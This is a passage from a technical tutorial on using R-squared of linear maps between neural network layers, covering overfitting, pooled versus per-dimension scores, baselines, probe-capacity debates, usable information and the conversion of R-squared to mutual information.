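The closed-form solution has no step size. It multiplies by the inverse of $X^\top X$, which divides each direction by its own variance, so it finds both weights at once. In the example, the average products of the source numbers with the target are 100 and 1. Dividing them by the variances, 10,000 and 1, gives the correct weights, 0.01 and 1.

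The condition number of the covariance matrix is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest over all principal directions. It is 10,000 in the example. Whipp measured a condition number of about 30 million for the inputs to an early feed-forward layer of GPT-2. Gradient descent reached an R-squared of only about 0.25 there after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution scored 0.95. It closed the gap within about 50,000 steps, far fewer than the condition number suggests, presumably because the weakest directions had little to do with the target.

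Computers often store activations in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Solving the closed-form equations with a condition number of 30 million can lose all seven in the weakest directions. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, which is enough. A small ridge penalty also helps because it keeps the smallest variances from getting too close to zero.

Some problems are too large to solve directly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) predicts the scores of learned features at one layer from those at the previous layer, and the full weight matrix would have been very large. It uses LSMR, an iterative method for least-squares problems, to approach the same ridge solution without storing that matrix. Anyone who uses an iterative method should check its result against the exact solution on a smaller problem, or at least confirm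 that running many more steps does not change the score.

### Overfitting and sample size

A map with many weights can fit data that contain no relation at all. If the target is pure noise, unrelated to a source with *d* dimensions, the expected R-squared of least squares on its own *n* training rows is

$$\frac{d}{n-1} .$$

With 768 source dimensions and 1,000 rows, this is 768/999, or about 0.77. A researcher who scored the map on its training rows would report that the source predicts 77% of the variance in an unrelated target. On new rows, the same map does much worse than guessing the mean because it adds its fitted noise to every prediction. For Gaussian sources, the expected squared error on new rows is about $n/(n-d)$ times the target's variance, which gives the held-out column below.

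| Training rows | R-squared on the training rows | Held-out R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | -3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.15 | -0.18 |
| 15,000 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | -0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | -0.01 |

These figures apply to each target dimension separately, so a wider target does not make the overfitting worse. A wider source does make it worse, and with 4,096 source dimensions, even 15,000 rows give an R-squared of 0.27 on pure noise.

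Overfitting can also hide a real relation. Suppose the best possible linear map predicts half of the target's variance. With 768 dimensions and 1,000 rows, least squares would score about 0.88 on the training rows and about -1.2 on new ones. A negative held-out score can therefore mean that the sources and targets are unrelated or that the sample is too small. Ridge regression usually distinguishes the two cases. A moderate penalty may recover part of the relation if there is one, and a large enough penalty makes the map predict roughly the mean, which gives a score near zero.

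In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted least-squares maps between layers of a GPT-2 model with 1,600 dimensions. They trained each map on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on 3,000 others, taking one random token position from each sentence. Sampling this way largely avoids correlated neighbours, but it leaves only 9,000 training rows. By the rule above, the expected held-out error would be about 1.2 times the smallest possible linear error, so a layer with a true linear share of 0.5 would have a held-out R-squared of about 0.39. Taking ten tokens from each sentence would have given more rows, though not ten times as much independent data.

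Varying the sample size is a good way to detect overfitting. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a small transformer on artificial sentences generated from a tree of hidden symbols, and measured how much of the activations' variance each symbol explained. A symbol with no real effect still appears to explain a small share, but this share shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size. They ran each fit on 65,536 sentences and again on 262,144, and reported a share only if it changed by less than a factor of two. A share due only to noise would have fallen by a factor of four. A similar test for held-out scores is to refit on a quarter of the training documents. If the score drops substantially, the full sample is probably still too small.

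### When there are fewer inputs than dimensions

The number of rows can be misleading when many of them repeat the same input, because the fit depends on the number of distinct inputs. If there are no more distinct inputs than source dimensions, even a layer with random weights can usually predict any target perfectly.

Take the 32 sequences of five bits and a random layer with 768 units. The layer's activations form a table $X$ with 32 rows and 768 columns, and with random weights and a typical nonlinear function the rows are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix $XX^\top$ is then invertible. For any target table $Y$ at all, the weights

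$$W = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} Y$$

give $XW = XX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y = Y$, an exact fit. The target could be another layer, the first bit of the sequence or 32 random numbers. (The formula from step 5 fails with $\lambda$ = 0 in this case, because $X^\top X$ is not invertible, but with a tiny penalty it gives almost the same predictions.)

Holding back rows doesn't help if the held-back rows repeat inputs from the training set. A data set with 10,000 rows drawn from the 32 sequences would give an R-squared of 1 on the test rows too. The split has to be by sequence, for example fitting on 24 sequences and testing on the other eight.

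The same problem occurs in language models near the start of a text. Cagnetta and Acevedo's artificial language has only 32 possible first tokens and 256 possible pairs of first tokens, fewer than the transformer's 768 dimensions. They point out that a linear map can then recover every function of the text so far, even from a randomly initialised layer. At later positions there are many more possible texts, but a linear map from a random layer can still partly recover many variables.

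### Pooled and per-dimension R-squared

With many target dimensions there are two common ways to arrive at one number. Pooled R-squared adds up the squared errors and the variances over all dimensions before dividing:

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i-\hat{y}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i-\bar{y}\rVert^2} = \frac{\sum_j v_j R_j^2}{\sum_j v_j} ,$$

where *i* runs over rows, *j* runs over target dimensions, and $v_j$ and $R_j^2$ are the variance and the R-squared of dimension *j*. As the right-hand side shows, pooled R-squared is an average of the per-dimension scores, weighted by variance. The alternative is to compute $R_j^2$ for each dimension and report the plain mean or the median. Yom Din and colleagues use the mean over dimensions.

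The pooled R-squared can differ greatly from the mean or median R-squared of the individual dimensions. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 91 and an R-squared of 1, and nine others each have a variance of 1 and an R-squared of 0. The pooled score is 0.91, the mean is 0.1 and the median is 0. Whipp found a similar gap in block 2 of GPT-2, where the pooled R-squared was 0.996 and the median was 0.16. The map predicts almost all of the block's output as measured by squared length, but it predicts most of the individual output dimensions poorly.

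A few unusual rows can also dominate the pooled score. In many language models, the first token of a text has much larger activations than the rest. If the first of every 128 rows is such a token, and its squared distance from the mean is 1,000 times that of a typical row, first tokens account for 1,000/1,127, or 89%, of the total variance. A map that predicted only the difference between first tokens and the rest could then score 0.89. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, in one layer of the language model Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coordinate along the direction of greatest variance has a correlation of more than 0.999 with the activation's length. R-squared is worth computing both with and without the first tokens.

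One weakness of per-dimension scores is that they depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the target has two independent dimensions, one with a variance of 9 that the map predicts perfectly and one with a variance of 1 that it cannot predict. The mean score is 0.5 and the pooled score is 0.9. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, each new dimension has a variance of 5 and an unpredicted variance of 0.5, so the mean score rises to 0.9 while the pooled score stays the same. This dependence matters less for individual neuron activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and so gives the axes a meaning. In the residual stream the axes are closer to arbitrary, so the pooled score is easier to defend.

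Some of the per-dimension scores may be negative. In two blocks of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, Whipp measured pooled scores of about 0.04 to 0.07 and medians of -0.02 and -0.21. The map predicted the median output dimension worse than that dimension's mean would have, while a few high-variance dimensions kept the pooled score above zero. Researchers should leave negative scores as they are, because replacing them with zero before averaging hides how bad the fit is. A dimension that is constant on the test rows has no R-squared, since the denominator is zero, and one that is nearly constant can have a hugely negative score. Such dimensions distort the median much less than the mean.

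### Two definitions of explained variance

In research on sparse autoencoders, it is easy to mistake a difference in formulas for a finding. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers judge it partly by how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explains. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, tested whether simple clustering could do as well on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512 dimensions. The clustering method replaced each activation vector with the centre of one of several thousand clusters.

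At first, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only autoencoders with more than 100 active features matched. But the two sets of scores used different formulas. Heimersheim had computed the unexplained share for clustering by dividing the total squared error by the total variance, as in pooled R-squared. The autoencoder scores came from SAEBench, a benchmark that instead computed a ratio for every row and averaged the ratios:

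$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lVert y_i-\hat{y}_i\rVert^2}{\lVert y_i-\bar{y}\rVert^2} .$$

This version gives more weight to rows near the mean, where the denominator is small. If four target values are -3, -1, 1 and 3 and every prediction is off by 0.5, the squared errors add up to 1 and the squared distances from the mean add up to 20, so the pooled formula gives an explained share of 0.95. The four separate ratios are 0.028, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.028, and their average gives an explained share of 0.86. The average is undefined if a row lies exactly at the mean, like the middle row of the five-pair example.

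After Heimersheim applied the same definition throughout, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, which was comparable to ordinary sparse autoencoders and worse than the better ones. Heimersheim no longer saw the result as evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. The original code had also left out the mean when computing the variance, which inflates the score. For example, a target with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 would appear to have a variance of 26, and always guessing 5 would seem to explain 96% of it. Heimersheim judged that the missing mean had made little difference here and that the definition had made a large one.

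The two definitions were roughly proportional, but the ratio differed between layers 3 and 4. It is therefore fairly safe to compare methods on one layer as long as all the scores use the same formula, but not to compare scores across layers or papers.

### Reference values

Whether an R-squared of 0.8 is impressive depends on how well a much simpler predictor would score. Always predicting the target's mean gives an R-squared of zero by definition, apart from a small deviation because the training and test means differ slightly. Three other reference scores take more work to obtain.

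The researcher can check the whole procedure by shuffling the pairs, so that each source row is matched with a target row from a different input, and then refitting and rescoring the map. The held-out score should be close to zero or slightly negative, as in the table for pure noise. A clearly positive score is a sign of leakage between the training and test rows. In a language model, it also helps to pair whole documents at random while keeping the token positions aligned, so that the fifth token of one text goes with the fifth token of another. Any remaining score comes from what all texts have in common at a given position.

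Comparing the network with an untrained copy that has random weights shows how much of the score depends on training. A random layer preserves much of its input, and residual connections carry the embedding forward whatever the weights are. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts the activations of one attention head from those of a few others, and tracks the strongest predictive links during training. At initialisation, almost all of these links connect heads in different layers. After 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, links within a layer are more common. The untrained network is needed to tell that training produced this pattern.

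For two points in the residual stream, the natural reference is the identity map, which predicts that the later activations equal the earlier ones. Yom Din and colleagues found that their fitted maps scored higher than the identity map in both GPT-2 and BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most layers, so the fitted map's score there was not due only to activations carrying over unchanged.

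The identity map can score low even when the relation is linear. For example, if the target is the negative of the source, the identity map has an R-squared of -3 and a fitted map has an R-squared of 1. A fitted map's high score is unimpressive, however, if the identity map also scores high.

### Predicting the sum or the update

Suppose that the source is a residual-stream activation with a variance of 9, and that the layers in between add an update with a variance of 1 that is independent of the source. The target is the sum of the two and has a variance of 10. The best linear prediction is the source itself, which leaves the update as the error:

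$$R^2_{\text{sum}} = 1 - \frac{1}{10} = 0.9 .$$

The identity map also scores 0.9, so the fitted map has found nothing beyond what the residual connection carries over. If we make the update the target instead, the best prediction is its mean, the error is again 1, and

$$R^2_{\text{update}} = 1 - \frac{1}{1} = 0 .$$

For ordinary least squares, the error is always the same for both targets. Subtracting the source from the target changes the best weights by exactly the identity matrix and leaves the residuals alone. One score therefore gives the other:

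$$1-R^2_{\text{update}} = \left(1-R^2_{\text{sum}}\right)\frac{V_{\text{sum}}}{V_{\text{update}}} ,$$

where the two *V*s are the variances of the sum and of the update. With variances of 10 and 1, an R-squared of 0.97 for the sum corresponds to 0.7 for the update. The difference between 0.9 and 0.97 looks small, but in this example it separates an update that the source cannot predict from one that it mostly can.

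With ridge regression, the choice of target also affects the fit, because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. This pulls the map towards a constant prediction when the target is the sum, and towards carrying the source forward unchanged when the target is the update. The second is usually the more sensible default in the residual stream.

### The direction of prediction

R-squared depends on the direction of prediction, as it did for the five bits and the 32 units. Suppose one layer contains two independent numbers, *a* and *b*, each with a variance of 1, and another layer contains only *a*. The layer with both numbers predicts the other perfectly, with a weight of 1 on *a* and 0 on *b*, so R-squared is 1. In the reverse direction, *a* predicts itself perfectly but doesn't help predict *b*. The variance of *b* is therefore unexplained, which is 1 out of a total of 2, and the pooled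 R-squared is 0.5.

The asymmetry can be much larger in a wide layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo could linearly predict one of the hidden symbols from the activations in the third layer of their transformer with an R-squared close to 1, although the symbol explained no more than about 10% of the activations' variance. The symbol occupied its own directions in activation space, and a linear map can pick out such directions even when they contribute little to the total variance. Someone who measured only the map from activations to symbol might have concluded that the layer mostly represented that symbol.

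Reporting R-squared in both directions can distinguish several cases. If both scores are high, the two layers have much the same linearly readable content. If only one is high, the target in that direction may contain part of what the source contains, or a simplified version of it. If both are low, neither layer linearly predicts much of the other, though they could still share a few directions that account for little variance in either.

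### A reporting checklist

- The network, the exact location of the source and target activations, and the number of dimensions of each.
- The data set, the number of documents and rows, and whether the rows include first tokens. If inputs repeat, the number of distinct inputs.
- The rule for splitting the data and the number of documents in each part.
- The solver, the numerical precision, and whether the map has a constant. For ridge regression, any standardisation, the range of penalties and the chosen value.
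- The formula for R-squared, written out.
- Pooled and median per-dimension R-squared on the held-out rows, with an interval from resampling documents, and the training score beside them.
- The held-out score after refitting on a quarter of the training documents.
- The scores for shuffled pairs and an untrained network and, in the residual stream, for the identity map.
- For a target in the residual stream, the R-squared of the update as well as that of the sum.
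- The scores in both directions, or the reason for reporting only one.

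## Why restrict the predictor to linear maps

With enough training data, a neural network can predict a target at least as well as any linear map, so restricting the predictor to linear maps needs a reason. Researchers have debated this choice mostly for probes that predict labels, and only some of their arguments apply when the target is another layer's activations. The theory of usable information makes the choice explicit by measuring how much a source helps predict a target when only certain predictors are allowed.

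### Usable information

Suppose a spy intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they don't help a spy who lacks the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) uses a similar example to motivate a definition of information that takes the observer's abilities into account.

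They start with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors that the observer may use. Each predictor *f* takes a source value *x* and assigns a probability (or a density) $f[x](y)$ to every target value *y*. It can also predict without a source, which they write as $f[\varnothing]$. Usable information is the uncertainty without the source minus the uncertainty with it, each under the best predictor in the family:

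$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] \;-\; \min_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big] .$$

The logarithm penalises a predictor for giving a low probability to the value that occurs. The family must include predictors that do not use the source, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as an observer-relative generalisation of Shannon's measure.

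Mutual information is the same in both directions, but usable information depends on which variable is used to predict the other. In the example with five bits and 32 units, a linear map predicted the bits perfectly from the units but explained only 16% of the units' variance from the bits. Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An observer limited to fast computations can predict such a function's output from its input, but not the input from the output.

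Processing the source can also increase its usable information about the target, but never its mutual information with the target. In the example where the target is the square of the source, a linear map can't extract any information about the target from the source. If a layer first squares the source, a linear map predicts the target perfectly, although the mutual information is 1.52 bits before and after. Trained networks similarly make class labels easier to predict linearly. Alain and Bengio found that a linear probe misclassified 99% of images when given ResNet-50's input pixels, and 31% when given activations from its last block. The later activations can't contain more information about the class than the pixels do, but the network has made that information usable by a linear classifier.

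Finally, usable information can be much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for families that are not too flexible, the estimate from a sample approaches the true value at a known rate. For linear maps with bounded weights, and source and target vectors no longer than 1, the error is at most about 0.2 nats with 30,000 rows and 95% confidence. This bound is loose, because usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats here, but quadrupling the rows halves the bound, and it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. By contrast, McAllester and Stratos showed that a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of the number of rows. The limit on the linear map's weights is essential, because unrestricted least squares can fit pure noise when the source has nearly as many dimensions as there are rows.

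### From squared error to R-squared

R-squared follows from usable information if we choose a particular family. Suppose every predictor has to answer with a Gaussian distribution that has a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the target's *d* dimensions, and can choose only the centre, $\hat{y}$. Its penalty for one row is

$$-\ln f[x](y) = \frac{\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) .$$

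The last term is the same for every predictor, so it cancels when we subtract one uncertainty from the other. Without the source, the best centre is the target's mean, and the average squared error is the target's total variance. With the source, the best centre is the least-squares prediction. Writing MSE for its average squared error, we get

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{MSE}}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{2\sigma^2}\,R^2 .$$

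Xu and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 1/2, which makes usable information equal to R-squared times the total variance. For any $\sigma^2$, a perfect prediction would give usable information of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/(2\sigma^2)$, and dividing by this maximum leaves R-squared. This R-squared is pooled across dimensions, because the Gaussian has the same variance in each one and so their squared errors count equally in the sum.

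In the example with five pairs, the target's variance is 4 and the average squared error is 0.08. With $\sigma^2$ = 1/2, the usable information is 3.92 nats out of a possible 4, so R-squared is 0.98. In the reverse direction it is 1.96 nats out of a possible 2, and R-squared is again 0.98. The number of nats depends on the assumed variance and on the target's units, while R-squared depends on neither. (A predictor that also fits its own variance leads to a logarithmic formula in bits instead.)

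### How the family changes the score

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, reach R-squared from a different starting point, the question of when two layers are similar. They call layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ similar if, for someone who knows one of them, the network's input *X* adds nothing usable about the other. To measure what the input adds about $Z_2$, they take the observer's uncertainty about $Z_2$ given $Z_1$ alone and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the observer also has the input. The network is deterministic, so the input fixes $Z_2$, and they set the remaining uncertainty to zero. With a Gaussian of fixed variance, the uncertainty given $Z_1$ alone becomes, up to constants, the mean squared error of predicting $Z_2$ from $Z_1$. Dividing by the variance of $Z_2$ and subtracting from 1 gives the score

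$$S_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1\to Z_2) = 1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal{V}}\mathrm{MSE}\big(Z_2,\psi(Z_1)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_2)},$$

which is R-squared. They take the lower of the scores in the two directions as the similarity, so a layer that contains everything in another layer and much more does not count as similar to it.

Setting the remaining uncertainty to zero is questionable for a linear family. The input determines $Z_2$, but a linear map usually can't compute $Z_2$ from the input, so the observer remains uncertain. Deriving R-squared directly from Xu and colleagues' definition avoids this step and gives the same result.

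They also prove that enlarging the family never lowers the score. If every predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ is also in $\mathcal{W}$, the smallest error in $\mathcal{W}$ is at most the smallest error in $\mathcal{V}$, and the target's variance doesn't change. This holds in each direction, and therefore for the lower of the two scores. For example, let the source contain independent numbers *a* and *b*, each with a variance of 1, and let the target contain 2*a* and *b*. A map that can only rotate or reflect the source scores 0.8, because it can't stretch *a*. If it can also multiply everything by one common factor, the best factor is 1.5 and the score is 0.9. An unrestricted linear map scores 1. The proof applies to the best predictor in each family, but with a finite sample, a larger family can overfit and get a lower held-out score.

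Almudévar and Ortega compared these three families on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six data sets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. They made 12,459 comparisons between layers, always between two fully connected networks or two convolutional ones. In every comparison, the unrestricted linear map scored highest and the pure rotation lowest, as the proof requires.

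Almudévar and Ortega's more informative test was whether R-squared agrees with standard measures of similarity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar each pair of inputs is within a layer, then compares these similarities between layers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between pairs of inputs in each layer and compares the rankings. SVCCA keeps only the strongest directions in each layer, then finds correlated directions between the two layers. The R-squared of the map that rotates and rescales accounted for 93.7% of the variance in CKA, 91.2% in RSA and 65.0% in SVCCA. They attribute the weaker agreement with SVCCA to the directions it discards.

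These figures come only from the fully connected networks and don't involve the unrestricted linear map, so they don't show that an ordinary least-squares R-squared would agree with CKA equally well. In the example with 2*a* and *b*, least squares gives a perfect score to layers that differ in shape, but CKA does not.

Almudévar and Ortega also stitched networks together, using a small trained map to feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another. As R-squared between two layers approached 1, the stitched network almost always kept more than 95% of the receiving network's accuracy. It often did so even when R-squared was low, because classifying an image requires only part of the information in a layer. The proof applies to any architecture, but they tested no transformers and leave open whether the empirical results extend to them.

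### The argument over probe capacity

Alain and Bengio limited the capacity of their probes, meaning the range of functions a probe can learn, by keeping them linear. They had two reasons. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so training pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable. Fitting a linear classifier also can't get stuck in a local minimum. Their probes measure how close the network has come, at a given layer, to the linear separation that its last layer needs.

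Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train. For a label *T* and activations *R*, any probe *q* gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(t\mid r)\big] .$$

A more accurate probe raises the lower bound on mutual information, bringing it closer to the true value. If the goal is to measure how much information the activations contain about the label, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

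Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT almost certainly produces different activations for different sentences, so its activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences themselves. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. In their experiments, English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT and to 0.39 bits using fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In six of eleven languages, BERT appeared to provide less information than fastText. This is impossible for the true values, and they attribute it to limited training data. They conclude that future work should measure how easily a probe can extract information, and mention usable information as a possible first attempt.

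Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, keep the ordinary definition of mutual information and treat a linear probe's estimate as a loose lower bound on it. They probed a 24-layer speech model for the word being spoken. The linear estimate peaked in the middle of the network, although the true mutual information can't increase with depth. When they trained all the later layers as part of the probe, the estimates were higher. The peak is therefore an artefact of a weak probe if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but it is a real result if the goal is to measure usable information, because it shows where a linear map can best identify the word.

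*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) ranks probes by their information estimates, but acknowledges that its real aim is to find out how a representation is organised, such as whether a few neurons or many encode a property.

A third concern is that a flexible probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving every distinct word a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising them word by word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They probed the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

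| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues reply that memorising words is part of knowing a language, and they see no reason to penalise a probe for being good at it.

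Another weakness of control tasks is that a high control score can reflect the activations as well as the probe. The random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually make the word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts to the language model. It scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags. This would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the other experiments indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang had seen a related effect in ELMo, where the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property, which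 is too strong when word identity alone predicts most of the labels.

### When the target is another layer

The case for the best possible probe largely disappears when the target is a later layer of the same network. The layers between the source and the target already compute the target exactly, provided the source includes everything they take as input. In a transformer, the activations at one token are usually not enough, because attention also draws on other token positions. Given the full input, a sufficiently flexible predictor would learn to imitate the intervening layers and approach an R-squared of 1, whatever those layers do. This is the most extreme form of Hewitt and Liang's concern. A linear map can imitate the layers only to the extent that their effect is linear, so its R-squared is a useful measure of that linearity.

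Flexible predictors are more useful for predicting earlier layers from later ones, or for predicting between separately trained networks, where no perfect predictor is guaranteed to exist. A high score shows that the source contains the target's content in some form, but a low score may mean either that the content is missing or that the predictor's training failed.

Memorisation is a smaller problem for a linear map between layers, because the map can fit little noise when the data has many more rows than source dimensions. A researcher can still adapt the control task by assigning a random vector to each distinct token and predicting those vectors from the source. The score measures how well a linear map can recognise tokens, and this ability may explain part of the map's success on the real target.

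Shuffled targets are a simpler control. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses them for numerical targets, retraining the probe on randomly permuted values ten times and reporting

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}} .$$

If the error is squared and the control probe learns to predict the mean, this score equals R-squared. Overfitting by the control probe raises the score above R-squared. With 768 source dimensions and 5,000 rows, the control probe's error is about 1.18 times the target's variance, so a map with a held-out R-squared of 0.5 would score 0.58. It is therefore better to report R-squared and the shuffled score separately.

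Shuffling only within groups can rule out the explanation that a predictor succeeds just by detecting the group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning succeeds. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The equivalent control for prediction between layers pairs activations from different documents at the same token position.

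### Conditional probing

Even without memorisation, a source can predict a target because both contain something obvious, such as the identity of the current token. The usual remedy is to fit one probe on the source and another on a baseline, such as the token's embedding, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference can be misleading when the source and the baseline contain different information. A layer that encoded parts of speech only for ambiguous words would score below the embedding, even though it contained what the embedding lacked.

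*Conditional probing* instead fits one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the source together. For a baseline *B*, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,X),$$

the usable information that the source adds to the baseline. Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the uncertainty about the target under the best predictor in the family.

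The same method works with R-squared. Suppose a target is the sum of independent numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, with variances of 8, 1 and 1, and the baseline contains *a*. A source that contains only *a* scores 0.8, and one that contains only *b* scores 0.1. Subtracting the baseline's score of 0.8 gives 0 and -0.7. Adding each source to the baseline and refitting shows that the source with *a* still adds nothing, but the source with *b* raises R-squared from 0.8 to 0.9, explaining half of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. The combined map has more dimensions and overfits more easily than the baseline alone, so each fit needs its own ridge penalty, and both need to be scored on the same held-out rows.

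In the language model RoBERTa, subtracting the embedding's result from each layer's suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lose mainly information already in the embedding, and that the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. In ELMo, subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits more than the embedding and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information already in the embedding. For named entities and sentiment in RoBERTa, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

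### The objection that linear maps are arbitrary

One could object that the theory of usable information gives no reason to prefer linear maps. Quadratic maps and networks with one hidden layer are equally valid families, and each would give a different score for the same pair of layers.

One reason is that networks themselves apply linear maps to their activations, as each transformer layer does to the residual stream. Information that a linear map can extract is therefore available to the next layer in a single step, apart from the effect of normalisation. This is a good but partial reason to start with linear maps, because most layers then apply a nonlinear function, and several layers together can extract much more. The network also may not use the information that the linear map finds.

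*Conditional probing* treats the predictor family as a hypothesis about the form of the relation, chosen for reasons outside the theory. Fitting a linear map then tests whether the relation is linear, and a low score is evidence against linearity but doesn't show that the layers are unrelated. Almudévar and Ortega also regard the choice of family as a freedom that lets researchers say what they mean by "similar". Alternatives to R-squared require a choice too, because binned estimates depend on the bins and neural estimates on the critic.

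The most practical way to check what a linear map misses is to fit several nested families of predictors and report all the scores. If a rotation scores 0.3, a linear map 0.6 and a small network 0.9 on the same held-out rows, the layers are closely related, and the linear map misses about a third of what the network predicts. If the small network also scores 0.6, there is no evidence that the linear map misses anything, although a larger network or more data might still reveal a nonlinear relationship.

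## Comparing R-squared with an information estimate

R-squared is a share of variance and mutual information is a number of bits, so a researcher has to convert one into the other before comparing them. When the source and target are jointly Gaussian, an exact formula converts R-squared into mutual information. For other distributions, the same formula gives a lower bound on the mutual information once it is corrected for the shape of the target's distribution.

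### The formula for one target number

Take one target number with variance *v* and a source with any number of dimensions. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the source and target numbers follows a bell curve. The entropy of a Gaussian with variance *v* is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$. Once we know the source, the target is still Gaussian. It is centred on the least-squares prediction, and its variance is $(1-R^2)v$ whatever the source values are. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

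$$I = \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\,v) - \tfrac12\log_2\big(2\pi e\,(1-R^2)\,v\big) = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-R^2).$$

| R-squared | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.50 bits |
| 0.75 | 1.00 bit |
| 0.90 | 1.66 bits |
| 0.99 | 3.32 bits |
| 0.999 | 4.98 bits |

Each extra bit of mutual information divides the unexplained variance by four, so the conversion is very sensitive when R-squared is near 1. Raising R-squared from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.015 bits, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds half a bit. If R-squared is 0.99 ± 0.005, the mutual information could be from 3.0 to 3.8 bits.

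*The sign rule and beyond* (2013), a neuroscience study of how groups of neurons encode a stimulus, uses the same relation to put the performance of the best linear readout on the scale of mutual information.

The R-squared in the formula should come from held-out rows. In the earlier example of pure noise with 768 source dimensions and 1,000 rows, the training R-squared of 0.77 would convert to 1.06 bits, even though the true mutual information is zero.

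### Targets that are not Gaussian

The formula can badly overstate the information when the target isn't Gaussian. The earlier witness reports a coin toss correctly nine times out of ten. With heads coded as 1 and tails as -1, the report and the coin have a correlation of 0.8 and an R-squared of 0.64. The Gaussian formula gives 0.74 bits, but their mutual information is only 0.53 bits. For two fair two-valued variables with correlation *r*, *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) gives the exact value, which is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $(1+r)/2$. If the witness is always right, R-squared is 1 and the Gaussian formula gives infinitely many bits, although a fair coin toss has only 1 bit of entropy.

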